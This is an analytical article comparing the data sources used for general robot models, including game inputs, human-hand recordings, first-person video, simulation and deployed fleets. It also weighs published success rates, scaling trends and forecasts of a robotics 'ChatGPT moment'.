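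Adding the YouTube videos improved navigation but hurt performance on LIBERO. Choi and colleagues suggest that handling objects depends on precise human data, while navigation depends more on planning and benefits from variety. This is plausible because a model can still learn which path to take through the orchard if a label puts a turn a few degrees off, but an error that small might make a gripper miss its target.

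This pattern is awkward for General Intuition, whose main asset is a huge collection of recorded inputs. In this study, recorded inputs alone helped most with handling objects, a task for which a gamepad is poorly suited. Navigation improved only after the team added publicly available video labeled by software. However, results from one small model are not conclusive, and Medal's clips offer variety as well as precise labels.

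### Agents that work through a screen

Google DeepMind has taken the idea of a general game player further, though only in virtual worlds. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent that receives the same picture as a human player and controls games with 96 keyboard keys and a mouse. It began as a small version of Gemini, Google's general AI model. The team trained it on recorded play from several commercial games and research environments, mixed with ordinary Gemini data so that it could still reason and converse. They then trained it by trial and error on tasks with checkable results.

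In these games, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and came close to human players. It nearly matched them at interacting with things and managing objects, but was further behind in combat and gathering resources. The human scores are slightly low because some tasks allowed only three seconds and people often ran out of time.

The team also tested the agent in games it hadn't trained on, including the Viking survival game ASKA, and in photorealistic scenes generated by the world model Genie 3. It could follow instructions in these settings too, although the Genie 3 tests produced only examples, not success rates. This makes General Intuition's basic idea more believable, since a mouse-and-keyboard policy can evidently transfer some skill to worlds that look different and have different rules. But the Genie 3 scenes are still virtual and accept key presses, and the SIMA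 Team describes transfer to physical robots as future work.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) go straight from office software to robot-like tasks in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*. A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates ordinary programs by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University, built programs that show a physical scene on the screen and provide controls for acting in it. They had standard Gemini models operate these programs with no training for the tasks. In a navigation program, for example, the agent presses a key to move forward, looks at the new picture and decides where to turn.

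This agent competed in four contests at ECCV 2026, a computer vision conference. It came first at finding the part of a 3D scan that a task requires, such as a drawer handle, and second at marking described objects in video. It came third in one navigation contest and sixth in the other, where it stopped within three metres of the target in 87.3% of runs, compared with 90.7% for the best entry.

Placing so high against specialised systems is impressive for an agent that nobody had adapted to these contests. But the agent relied heavily on other programs. In the video contest, it clicked on an object, and a specialised model called SAM 3 traced the object's outline and followed it through the video. This resembles a steering model that leaves a robot's leg movements to a walking controller. Two of the four contests involved no robot movement, and the navigation took place in scenes that paused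 while the agent chose its next action.

The results support de Witte's view that one model can control very different things through a screen, keyboard and mouse. But the agent was a general model that anyone can rent. If such models can already find their way through a building, his company's game-trained model has to offer something they lack.

Speed is the most obvious possible advantage of an action model trained on games. Such a model can respond many times a second, while Aggarwal and Welleck's agent could send up to 16 inputs before it looked at a new screenshot. The researchers expect general models to catch up. In a simulation with two robot arms, they trained an ordinary vision-language model with 9 billion parameters to write the arms' movements as text. It succeeded in 56% of attempts, compared with 59% for Physical Intelligence's π0.5 after training on the same 1,000 demonstrations.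 With 1,000 test cases, that difference is within the margin of error.

That model needed about 0.4 seconds per action and received one new image a second. This was fast enough for the gift boxes in the simulation. A robot walking through an office at 1 metre per second would travel a metre between images, which is too far if somebody steps out from behind a desk. Aggarwal and Welleck also accept that humanoids will need a more compact way to represent actions, because writing out a command for every motor would make each movement slower to generate.

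## How far have general robot models come by other routes?

Most of General Intuition's competitors train on data that more closely resemble a robot's work. Some record people steering robots. Others put sensors on people's hands, film a job from the worker's point of view, or collect data from simulators and from robots already working in factories. Judging by published results, their models handle objects much better than models trained on video games, and one of them can attempt a new task after a single demonstration lasting a few seconds.

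### Recordings of robots

Physical Intelligence trains π0.7 on recordings of many robots, some steered by people and others acting by themselves, along with video of people and material from the web. In its most striking test, the model had to fold a T-shirt with two UR5e arms. Its training data included these heavy industrial arms, but never doing laundry. Most of the folding data came from a much smaller two-armed robot. The shirt started flat on the table, and an attempt succeeded only if the robot completed all three folds and got full marks for neatness.

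Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time. They compared it with ten of the company's most experienced teleoperators, who had an average of 375 hours at the controls but had never folded a shirt with these arms. Each made three attempts without practising first, and together they succeeded 80.6% of the time. No number of successes in 30 attempts gives 80.6% (24 would be 80.0% and 25 would be 83.3%), so the true number of attempts was probably slightly different.

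The two rates are less comparable than they look. With about 30 attempts, a measured rate of 80% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 63% to 90%. The operators would probably have improved with an hour's practice, and a world model helped π0.7 by generating pictures of how the shirt should look next.

Still, the model did more than replay movements from the smaller robot. Operators of that robot often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but on the UR5e the model gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits those arms better.

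The model had more trouble with longer tasks that were new to it. When the team told a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it did part of the job after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The team then trained the model's language policy on those spoken instructions, without any new teleoperation, and the robot could do the job alone about as well as it had with coaching.

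The air fryer wasn't entirely new, though. After a long search, Ai and colleagues found two recordings of a robot closing one, and some related footage in the public dataset DROID. They acknowledge that it is hard to tell which tasks are truly new to a model with so much training data. They report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time at tasks it trained on, and 60–80% of the time at new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. A failure rate of 20–40% is acceptable in a demonstration, but not in a business such as a restaurant.

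Google DeepMind's newest robot models also build on a vision-language model. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a model that controls a humanoid from its feet to its fingertips. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) followed in November, promising better dexterity, reliability and safety.

The July model was much better with simple grippers than with humanlike hands. According to eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2*, which draws on DeepMind's figures, the model succeeded in 89.6% of precise insertions with a two-fingered gripper, but in only 40% of attempts at a ziplock bag with a humanlike hand. The tasks were also different, so the type of hand may not explain the whole gap, but DeepMind says that working with several fingers "remains challenging".

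The most useful DeepMind experiment for judging de Witte's forecast tested Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, a version that runs on the robot itself, on two robots it had not been trained on before fine-tuning (Google DeepMind, 2026). The experiment compared it with the previous version of the model.

| Robot | Version | Success with least data | Success with most data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SO101 arm | Previous | 0.0% | 6.7% |
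| SO101 arm | New | 6.7% | 53.3% |
| Dexmate robot | Previous | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Dexmate robot | New | 24.4% | 75.6% |

The percentages are consistent with as few as 15 trials per result on the SO101 and 45 on the Dexmate robot, so the exact values are uncertain, but the pattern is clear enough. A better base model made each hour of new data far more useful, yet it still did poorly with little data from the new robot. This supports the weaker version of General Intuition's forecast, that a general base reduces the need for robot data, more than it supports the stronger one.

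### Recordings of human hands

LiYuan (2026) reports in *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* that former researchers from Google DeepMind and Boston Dynamics founded Generalist in 2024. The company collects most of its data without robots. It gives people simple grippers with cameras, which they use to do ordinary work in homes, warehouses and factories. These people can feel what they are holding and work at close to normal speed, which is difficult when steering a robot remotely.

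Generalist released GEN-1 in April 2026. It pretrained the model on more than 500,000 hours of such recordings and no robot data, then added about an hour of data from the robot for each task. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Task | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2 | 50 | 99 |
| Folding boxes | 13 | 81 | 99 |
| Packing phones | 42 | 62 | 99 |

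Generalist's headline averages of 19%, 64% and 99% exactly match the results on these three tasks, so they are weak evidence about other kinds of work. But the first two columns show the same model with and without pretraining, a comparison General Intuition has not published. The difference is large, so GEN-0 evidently learned something from human recordings that carried over to a robot's body.

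The step from 64% to 99% is harder to interpret. GEN-1 had more data and computing power, but it also learned by trial and error on the tasks, used additional human guidance and ran with new software. Generalist says it is more accurate to call GEN-1 a system than a model.

Generalist reports unbroken runs of over 200 vacuums, 200 boxes and 100 phones. If the runs weren't chosen because they went well, 200 successes in a row put the true success rate above 98.5% with 95% confidence, which is close to what a factory needs. However, Generalist says that some of the tasks it tried did not reach 99%. Each run also repeats one job, so the runs are better evidence of reliability than of generality. GEN-1 folded a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 seconds for earlier models.

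Generalist's next model was a better test of generality. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes how a person performs a task once with a pair of handheld grippers, taking 3 to 12 seconds. The recording goes into the model's 30-second memory, much as a user might put an example into a chatbot's prompt. The robot then attempts the task without further training.

GEN-1.5 succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. After ten small updates on five minutes of data, or roughly 50 demonstrations per task, it succeeded 83% of the time. The company did not deliberately include these tasks in the pretraining data, and it does not report how many trials it ran.

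These results make General Intuition's eight minutes of robot data look less unusual. A model trained on data from human hands needed even less data to learn simple handling tasks, which are harder to learn from a game than navigation. Quick adaptation seems to be a benefit of large-scale pretraining in general, and games are one possible source of pretraining data.

Versions of GEN-1.5 that Generalist had fine-tuned only to put one block in a bowl sometimes sorted several blocks by colour, so the model might also put a marker in a cup without being shown how. Testing it with no demonstration, or with a demonstration of a different task, would show how much it learns from the demonstration.

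Some of its other behaviour is hard to explain as repetition of its training. After training on five minutes of sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush, the model used a banana as a brush. Given a dustpan instead, it lifted the block and tipped it into the bowl. Generalist searched nearly 1.9 million scenes in its pretraining data and found nothing closely resembling this.

LiYuan reports that Jim Fan, Nvidia's head of robotics research, suspects the model recovers well because its data include people's mistakes and corrections. Generalist trains on random stretches of continuous activity, including moments when somebody drops a screw and picks it up again. If Fan is right, training on Medal's highlights has another drawback.

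Other companies are following the same route. *Startup Releases 50-Billion-Parameter Physical General Foundation Model For Instant Robot Intelligence* (Koetsier, 2026) describes Natura-1, a model for robot hands that the startup Nature Will trained on over a million hours of human experience. Its real-world success rates are still an open question, so we can't yet conclude much from the larger dataset.

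### First-person video

Head-mounted cameras are even easier to distribute than special grippers, but their video contains no record of forces or commands. Joy Future Academy's *ZimaBlue* (2026) describes a way to use this video to train a world action model, which predicts the next moments of video and the robot's next actions together. The model first learns from video how scenes change when somebody pours, stacks or opens something. It then learns from recordings of several robots which commands produce such changes, and a final stage adapts it to one robot.

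The researchers tested this on a Franka arm with 12 tasks, including stacking bowls and closing a microwave. The model had no demonstrations of these tasks in the test scenes. It made ten attempts at each task, and one task involved placing three toys per attempt. Eight tasks used normal laboratory conditions, and four added flashing lights, unfamiliar tablecloths or distracting objects. All versions had the same final training on the Franka arm. The table gives success rates in percent.

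| Model and earlier training | Normal conditions | Altered conditions | All 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZimaBlue, no additional data | 46.7 | 15.0 | 36.1 |
| With 6,000 hours from several robots | 57.9 | 22.5 | 46.1 |
| With robot data and 60,000 hours of video | 82.9 | 35.0 | 66.9 |
| With robot data and 120,000 hours of video | 87.9 | 57.5 | 77.8 |
| π0.5, for comparison | 65.4 | 32.5 | 54.4 |
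| DreamZero, for comparison | 61.7 | 37.5 | 53.6 |

This is one of the best public experiments on the value of data without action labels, because the team changed only the earlier training data. The robot recordings account for 10 of the about 42 percentage points gained, and the video accounts for nearly 32. The video collection also includes real and simulated robots, so footage of people may not explain all of the video's share.

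The last 60,000 hours helped mostly in the altered scenes, where successes rose from 14 to 23 out of 40, a larger difference than chance would usually produce. The five-point gain under normal conditions could easily be luck. Homes have changing light and plenty of clutter, so the altered scenes are probably the better guide to everyday use.

ZimaBlue's design mattered as well as its data. A large network predicts how the scene will develop, and a small, fast one chooses actions from the newest images, so the robot can quickly correct a slipping grasp. Removing the small network lowered success from 77.8% to 63.9% overall and from 57.5% to 30.0% in the altered scenes. The overall drop was larger than the one from halving the video, which removed tens of thousands of hours. A faster version of the full system cut the delay from about 146 to 33 milliseconds and still succeeded in 75.0% of attempts.

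The tests used new arrangements of objects and scenes, but the robot arm was the same kind as in the recordings that make up DROID, the dataset for the final training stage. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well video prepares a model for an unfamiliar robot.

ZimaBlue needed little labelled data, which is the most troubling detail for General Intuition. Only about one hour in 20 came with robot actions, counting roughly 300 hours from the Franka arm. If a model can learn most of what it needs from plain video and learn how to link it to actions from a small robot dataset, the players' inputs in Medal's clips are worth less for tasks done with hands. They may still be valuable for navigation or fast reactions, which ZimaBlue's tests hardly covered.

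### Simulation and robots at work

Skild AI, a company in Pittsburgh, wants one model to control arms, humanoids, four-legged robots and forklifts. According to The Next Web's *The “GPT moment” for robots is already here* (2026), the model first learns from internet video of people, then trains in billions of simulated scenarios, and finally adapts to a job with a small amount of data from teleoperation and real use. Co-founder Abhinav Gupta compares this to learning tennis, where watching Roger Federer helps but a player also has to practise with a wet ball and in strong wind.

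The article gives no success rates, trials or baselines, so the best evidence for Skild's model is commercial. Hundreds of robots use it, including some on assembly lines at Nvidia's factory in Houston, and the company earned about $30 million in under six months of 2025. Customers presumably find the model useful for some jobs, but these figures don't show how much work each installation took, and Gupta says the company is still trying to reduce the data it needs for each new task.

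Robots in use also produce data. If 300 of them worked ten hours a day, they would record about 1.1 million hours a year, roughly twice the dataset behind GEN-1. The hours would be less varied, since a robot on an assembly line records much the same thing every day, and Goldberg's package-sorting robots have the same problem. But a working fleet also records the failures that customers care about, which are difficult to stage in a laboratory.

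Nvidia trains its GR00T models on robot recordings, human video and synthetic data. *ZimaBlue* reports results for GR00T N1.6 on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that changes the conditions of simulated tabletop tasks. After fine-tuning on the benchmark's training data, GR00T succeeded in 80.5% of tests on average. Its success rate was 95.4% with a new background and 92.6% with a new camera position, but only 33.5% when the robot's arm started in a different position. The ZimaBlue model scored 92.0% overall and 81.1% with a different starting position.

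This weakness matters because a real arm rarely starts from exactly the same position twice. Someone who saw only the average might think GR00T was fairly robust. The test took place entirely in simulation, so it doesn't measure how the model would do on a physical robot.

### Video and actions in one model

PsiBorg combines video and robot data more closely. According to NeuroAI Lab's *Robot Capabilities as Probabilistic Inference over Next Token Prediction*, the model converts images, depth, movement in the picture, camera position and robot actions into tokens, and learns to predict any of them from the others. Its training data include ordinary internet video, video of many different robots, and recordings of the two-armed robot YAM and its actions.

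The user tells the robot what to do by supplying a picture of the goal. PsiBorg first estimates how long it will take to get from the current scene to the goal, then predicts the next actions. Estimating the time first made the action predictions much better. The same network can also predict what an action will lead to, as a world model does, or judge how far a task has progressed. General Intuition builds separate models for acting and predicting, but PsiBorg suggests that one model could do both.

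The evidence for PsiBorg so far is a set of example videos in which the robot handles both familiar objects and ones it had not trained on. The training data included YAM, so the robot's body was not new to the model. The team has published no success rates, and it lists the paper, code and model as coming soon. The design is interesting, but nobody outside the team can yet compare its performance with that of the other models.

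### How much have outsiders checked?

The results for π0.7, Gemini Robotics and Generalist's models come only from their developers, as do Skild's account of its deployments and PsiBorg's examples. The closest thing to an outside test is one team running another team's public model, as the ZimaBlue researchers did with Physical Intelligence's π0.5.

That older model's scores vary widely between tests. It succeeded in 54.4% of attempts on ZimaBlue's real tasks and, without training on the altered scenes, 85.2% on LIBERO-Plus. It had no complete successes in the LAP-3B experiments on unfamiliar arms. A success rate depends on the test as much as on the model, and a team that designs its own test can easily choose tasks that suit its method without meaning to.

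Shared benchmarks limit this freedom, although the ZimaBlue team ran its own model on them and took some rivals' scores from public leaderboards. The best models are also hard to tell apart on these benchmarks. On LIBERO-Plus, again without training on the altered scenes, ZimaBlue beat π0.5 by only 1.5 points, compared with more than 23 points on the real arm. On RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated two-arm tasks, ZimaBlue averaged 94.5% and its closest rival 94.1%. Even with 100 trials per task in each of two conditions, that difference could be chance.

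RoboCasa365, a benchmark of simulated kitchen tasks, leaves more room for improvement. ZimaBlue came second on it to Xiaomi-Robotics-1, which was trained on 100,000 hours of real robot data. At the prices Chinese data buyers pay, that much data would cost very roughly $7 million to $15 million. General Intuition's January funding round was many times that amount. So although robot data is expensive per hour, a well-funded company can buy enough of it to compete with the alternatives.

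General Intuition has published no robot success rates to compare with these figures. Its model might do well on the navigation tasks that most of these developers neglect, or badly on a kitchen benchmark that requires a gripper. Public tests on both kinds of task would be more informative than another office demonstration.

### Does more data bring predictable progress?

Language model developers could plan ahead because prediction error fell smoothly as they added data, parameters and computing power. Generalist says the same holds for robots. According to LiYuan, Generalist's GEN-0 had more than 270,000 hours of data in November 2025. A model with 1 billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from more data, one with 6 billion clearly benefited, and models with 7 billion or more transferred what they had learned to new tasks more reliably. With more pretraining, the error in predicting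 actions fell on all 16 groups of new tasks, and success on real robots rose.

The trend seems to have continued. GEN-1.5's error on recordings outside its training data was still falling after more than eight months of pretraining. But Generalist changed the model's architecture and training method during that time, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from data.

A smooth fall in error doesn't translate into an equally smooth rise in success. Suppose a task has k steps, each step fails with probability e, and any failure ruins the task. The success rate is then

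S = (1 − e)^k ≈ exp(−ke)

For a 20-step task, GEN-0's average success rate of 64% corresponds to a failure rate of about 2.2% per step, and GEN-1's average of 99% to about 0.05%. GEN-1's failure rate per step is therefore about 44 times lower, and this factor is nearly the same for any number of steps.

Generalist's dataset only about doubled between the two models. In ZimaBlue's experiment, doubling the video raised success from 66.9% to 77.8%, which by the same formula cuts failures per step by a factor of 1.6. The two companies' data and tasks are too different for a precise comparison, but a gap this wide suggests that much of GEN-1's reliability comes from trial and error on each task and other improvements. If ZimaBlue's failures kept falling by a factor of 1.6 per doubling, it would need about 14 million hours of video to reach 99%. Two data points are too few to make that estimate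 reliable, but it helps explain why developers use more than pretraining to get the last few percent.

Prediction error is also an unreliable way to compare models from different developers. LAP-3B had only slightly lower error than the models it was compared with but a much higher success rate, while Yue and colleagues' game-playing models showed the opposite pattern. A developer can probably use falling error to tell whether its next model will be better than its last, but not when a robot will be ready for a customer.

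The number of hours is also a crude measure, because the variety of the data mattered so much for π0.7. General Intuition can claim both volume and variety, but it has not shown a curve like ZimaBlue's, which plots success on a real robot against hours of play while the robot data stays the same. Choi and colleagues' D2E study comes closest, with mixed results.

### What each source contributes

Developers increasingly combine several kinds of data, each of which captures something that others lack. Investors are also backing more than one approach. Jeff Bezos, for example, has backed General Intuition, Skild and Physical Intelligence.

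| Data source | Example | What it captures | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperated robots | Xiaomi-Robotics-1, 100,000 hours | Exact robot commands and the robot's own camera views | Low cost, natural speed and, often, a sense of touch for the operator |
| Devices on human hands | GEN-1, over 500,000 hours | Skilled handling, real contact, mistakes and recoveries | The robot's joints and limits, and most whole-body movement |
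| First-person video | ZimaBlue, over 120,000 hours | How people use objects in many different scenes | Commands and forces |
| Simulation | Skild, billions of scenarios | Exact actions, harmless failures and rare conditions | Fully realistic contact, soft materials and everyday clutter |
| Robots in use | Skild, hundreds of robots | Real working conditions and costly failures | Variety, and data on jobs robots can't yet do |
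| Video games | General Intuition, millions of hours | Players' inputs, navigation, quick decisions and other people's behaviour | Grip, touch, joint commands and real physics |

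## Is robotics about to have its ChatGPT moment?

People were predicting such a moment long before General Intuition did. A RobotShop forum thread, *AI robotics' 'GPT moment' is near*, links to a TechCrunch article with the same headline from 10 November 2023. The phrase has lasted partly because it can refer to two different events, the arrival of GPT-3 and that of ChatGPT.

### GPT-3 and ChatGPT

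In 2020 OpenAI showed that GPT-3 could take on a new language task from a few examples in its prompt, without retraining. A user could type three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word, and the model would usually continue the pattern. According to Generalist, GPT-3 averaged roughly 45% accuracy across a broad set of tasks with one example, and up to about 65% with around 100. It was often wrong, but one model could attempt a very wide range of tasks.

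ChatGPT followed about two and a half years later, in 2022, when OpenAI put a model trained to follow instructions into a free chat window. Reuters' *Chinese ‘robot brain’ startup sees ChatGPT-style breakthrough as soon as next year* (2026) credits the launch with bringing generative AI to a mass audience and showing its commercial potential.

General Intuition's claim resembles the arrival of GPT-3 because it concerns a base model for developers, and the company describes robotics as pre-GPT-3. But its office robot needed fine-tuning on eight minutes of robot data, while GPT-3 could pick up a task from its prompt. Skild AI's *Introducing S1* argues that robotics has been stuck in the era of BERT, an earlier Google language model that needed new data and fine-tuning for each use. By that standard, the model General Intuition has shown is like BERT, but quick to fine-tune.

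Two robot models from August 2026 come closer to GPT-3. Generalist's GEN-1.5 attempts short tasks after a single demonstration, and Skild's S1 attempts tasks of up to ten minutes after watching one video. LiYuan reports that GEN-1.5 reminded Ted Xiao, who worked on Google DeepMind's robot models, of using GPT-3 for the first time. Radical Ventures, which has invested in Generalist, writes that researchers at several leading labs called the model the "GPT-3 moment for robotics". The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* places robots one generation earlier because they still struggle with simple jobs such as untangling cables and chopping vegetables.

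Xiao makes a reasonable point about how the model learns, but The Information's label better describes the range of tasks it can do. GEN-1.5's 59% success rate is higher than GPT-3's 45%, but it comes from ten short handling tasks.

Researchers also disagree about how this ability arises. In *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, the roboticist Paxton (2026) writes that it doesn't seem to emerge naturally in robot models the way it did in language models, and that developers often have to train for it. Skild did so by specifying S1's training tasks only through demonstrations. Generalist says it didn't train GEN-1.5 for this ability. If that is right, the parallel with GPT-3 is closer than Paxton suggests.

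### What the forecast depends on

De Witte's forecast needs five things to be true:

1. A model with general pretraining beats one trained only for the job.
2. Enough suitable data exists for that pretraining.
3. Skills carry over from one body to another.
4. Adapting the model to a new job is cheap.
5. Robot makers will build on a base model that another company owns.

General pretraining helps developers who have few demonstrations. In *RoboCasa365* (2026), a pretrained model needed about a third as many demonstrations of simulated kitchen tasks to match a model trained on those tasks alone. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) cites a study in which pretraining cut the data needed for a task by a factor of three to five. That reduction would eliminate 67–80% of the data collection for each new task, so General Intuition's claim that "most" of this work will become redundant is not absurd.

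Pretraining's advantage shrinks as developers collect more data. In *Hi3R-VLA* (2026), pretraining on robot recordings raised the success rate by 18.6 percentage points with 5 demonstrations per task, but by only 6.5 points with 50. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) compares policies for picking up a ball with a cheap robot arm. With 12 demonstrations, the pretrained π0.5 reached the ball in 27 of 40 attempts, while ACT, a policy trained from scratch, reached it in 6 of 60. But pretraining did not raise the best performance the researchers saw, and they suggest trying ACT first when 100 or more demonstrations are available.

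*HiFi-UMI* (2026) found the opposite on an object-insertion task. A policy pretrained on recordings from handheld grippers did better with 800 demonstrations than one without that pretraining did with four times as many, and it stayed ahead as the data grew. The result may depend on the task and the fine-tuning method. In the ball experiment, one method of fine-tuning π0.5 changed 0.07% of the model's weights and failed, while another changed 16.7% and worked. For now, a general base looks most useful to companies whose robots change jobs often. A manufacturer that needs one motion repeated for years can probably afford to collect the data itself.

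**Data.** Language models could learn from text that people had already put on the web for their own reasons. Falkoff argued in 2025 that robotics had no such ready-made collection. General Intuition has a better answer to this than most of its rivals, because Medal's players also made their clips for their own reasons. But web text contains what a language model has to produce, while game clips contain button presses and not the forces or joint movements that a robot has to produce.

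Skild finds that no single source of robot data is best on cost, variety and closeness to the robot at once, and calls it short-sighted to rely on only one. Its comparison doesn't include games. Skild also says it spends three dollars on quality control for every dollar on data collection, because noisy data can make a model worse.

**Bodies.** Robots have different bodies, so a skill learned on one may not work on another. Language models never faced this problem, because a word is the same on every computer. Some good evidence suggests that skills carry over anyway. *Physical AI* (2026), a different survey with the same main title, notes that recordings from other robots improved π0.5. Skild's earlier walking model, LocoFormer, adapts to an unfamiliar body by keeping its recent experience in its prompt. S1 can watch a person's hands do a task and then do it with a robot's arms.

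However, five published models never fully succeeded on unfamiliar robot arms in the LAP-3B experiments. De Witte's claim avoids much of this difficulty because it covers only machines that people can control with gaming equipment.

Skild says its robot was potting a plant by itself 11 minutes after the team began recording the one video used to teach S1 the task. Recording took about six of those minutes. Skild estimates that such a video is as useful as about 380 robot demonstrations would be to a comparable model that takes instructions in words.

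The last part of the improvement still takes far more work. With 2,000 demonstrations, the comparison model reached a success rate of 86%, compared with S1's 66%. Generalist also says that skills GEN-1.5 picks up from a prompt are more brittle than those it learns through fine-tuning. Falkoff tells founders to expect to spend most of their engineering hours making robots robust, and neither result is much reason to plan otherwise.

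Silicon Canals points out that companies building language products accepted dependence on models such as GPT, Claude and Llama. Some robot makers seem willing to do the same. The Next Web reports that ABB Robotics, Universal Robots and Mobile Industrial Robots are building Skild's software into their machines.

They might not choose General Intuition, though. Sacra, a research firm, considers Nvidia's Cosmos the most serious threat to the company as a platform. Cosmos is a family of world models with downloadable weights, and Nvidia's partners already include Figure and Skild. Sacra also says General Intuition's position would weaken if data from working robots turned out to matter most, since companies that make both robots and their software are better placed to collect it.

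Robot makers could also use a general language model. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that GPT-6 Astra briefly topped a robot control benchmark called RoboDojo, ahead of π0.5. Astra chose exact gripper positions itself, whereas earlier language models mostly gave high-level instructions to another program. But it pauses for seconds between movements, which is too slow for most work, and it is too large to run on a robot. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that one large model may well be able to handle both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubted that Astra would take over, partly because it reacts poorly to sudden changes. If Zhang is right, the shared base that de Witte predicts for robotics could come from OpenAI.

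### Robots have to be built

Anyone with a browser could try ChatGPT on the day it came out, but a robot has to be manufactured, shipped, installed and repaired. Amazon bought the robot maker Kiva Systems in 2012 and, according to Falkoff, had deployed over 750,000 warehouse robots by early 2025. That averaged roughly 58,000 a year for a very rich company that owned the warehouses and knew exactly what it wanted the robots to do.

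A new model can reach existing machines faster, because their owners can download it. This helps General Intuition, since many drones and four-legged robots already accept steering commands. But many robots lack the computing power for a large model. Falkoff expects developers to shrink large models to fit, which makes them less general, or to do part of the computing in a data centre, which makes the robot depend on its network connection.

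If GEN-1.5 and S1 were the robotics equivalent of GPT-3, and the public took up robots after the same two and a half years that separated GPT-3 from ChatGPT, robotics would have its ChatGPT moment in early 2029. It would probably come later, because robots take time to build.

### Ten steps in a row

Mistakes are also harder to take back. Someone who gets a poor answer from a chatbot can ask again, and a wrong answer usually leaves everything else as it was. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

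pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a robot has a 60% chance of completing a task on each try, three independent tries raise its chance of succeeding at least once to about 94%. But it can try again only if the failed attempt leaves the scene intact.

*Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) shows that success over many tries is still useful to developers. Some of the robot policies it compares had similar success rates on a single try but different ones over many tries, and they performed differently after further training. For example, two policies could both have a 50% success rate if one succeeds half the time in every kitchen and the other always succeeds in half the kitchens and never in the rest. After ten tries in each kitchen, the first will almost certainly have succeeded at least once in all of them, so it can learn from successes everywhere, while the second will still have none in half of them.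 An unreliable base model can therefore be a good starting point for further training. Such a model may be enough for a GPT-3 event, but a robot's owner mostly cares whether it succeeds on the first try.

Long tasks make this worse because the success rates of the steps multiply. The table shows the chance of finishing a whole task if the steps are independent and the robot can't retry.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 30 steps |
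|---|---|---|
| 66% | 2% | Almost 0% |
| 90% | 35% | 4% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

The first row uses S1's 66% success rate on unfamiliar tasks, which is the share of steps it completed, not the share of ten-minute tasks it finishes alone. Skild had people rescue the robot after a failure so that every step could be graded. Videos of S1 show that it can finish some tasks alone, and Skild says it often tries again after a mistake. S1 would complete a ten-step task 29% of the time with one retry allowed at each step, and 67% of the time with two. Its success on whole tasks therefore depends heavily on how many of its mistakes can be undone.

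Even a high success rate can be too low for a business. If a robot does a job 1,000 times a day and each failure takes a worker five minutes to fix, a 99% success rate means the worker spends 50 minutes a day fixing failures. At 90%, the fixes take more than eight hours, so the robot needs a full-time helper. Chatbots could become popular despite frequent mistakes because their users were already present and could ignore a bad answer.

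### Who expects what

The table lists four recent forecasts from people whose companies would benefit if customers and investors believed them.

| Speaker | Date | Forecast | What the company sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | January 2026 | The ChatGPT moment is "nearly here" | Chips and software for robot models |
| Abhinav Gupta, Skild AI | August 2026 | A GPT moment starts within a year to a year and a half | Software for other companies' robots |
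| Gao Yang, Spirit AI | September 2026 | A GPT-3 milestone by mid-2027 | Robot software and its own wheeled humanoids |
| Wang Xingxing, Unitree | October 2026 | A ChatGPT moment in one to two years | Humanoid and four-legged robots |

Huang's remark, which The Next Web quotes from the CES trade show, includes no test or deadline. Nvidia benefits whichever robot company succeeds. It has invested in Skild and says S1 uses its technology for generating data, training, simulation and deployment.

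Gupta uses "GPT moment" to mean a gradual spread of robots. He expects them to fill factories and warehouses, then appear in airports and shopping malls, and reach homes last. He told The Next Web that this will take time because companies have to put robots into use "one by one". His forecast is the easiest of the four to fulfil, since he is predicting the start of a process and Skild already has hundreds of robots at work.

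Gao, Spirit AI's co-founder and chief scientist, forecast a GPT-3 milestone, though Reuters promised a "ChatGPT-style breakthrough" in its headline about him. He means that a person could speak to a robot and it would carry out reasonable actions "to attempt the task", which is a much lower bar than succeeding at it. He expects industrial uses over the next one to two years and simple commercial services after that, and calls homes far harder than either. Spirit AI's robots complete simple tasks in tidy, prearranged living rooms 90% of the time.

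Wang has changed his forecast several times. 澎湃新闻's *宇树科技王兴兴：过去犯的最大的错是不够相信AI* (2026) reports that in August 2025 he expected the moment within one to three years if things went well and within five at the slowest. In July 2026 he said two to three years at the earliest, according to 第一财经's *宇树科技王兴兴：具身智能的“ChatGPT时刻”有望最快在两三年内到来* (2026). A month later he kept that early estimate but said it could take five to ten years at the slowest, which moved his latest possible date from 2030 to 2036. By October he had shortened his forecast to one or two years.

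The stated reason for the October change is that Unitree had tested GPT-6 on its robots with good results, and Wang thinks GPT-7 might remove the remaining bottlenecks next year (China Daily, *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs*, 2026). Revising a forecast after such a result is reasonable, but the forecast now depends on a model that OpenAI hasn't released. It also assumes the breakthrough will come from a general language model, which is not what General Intuition is building.

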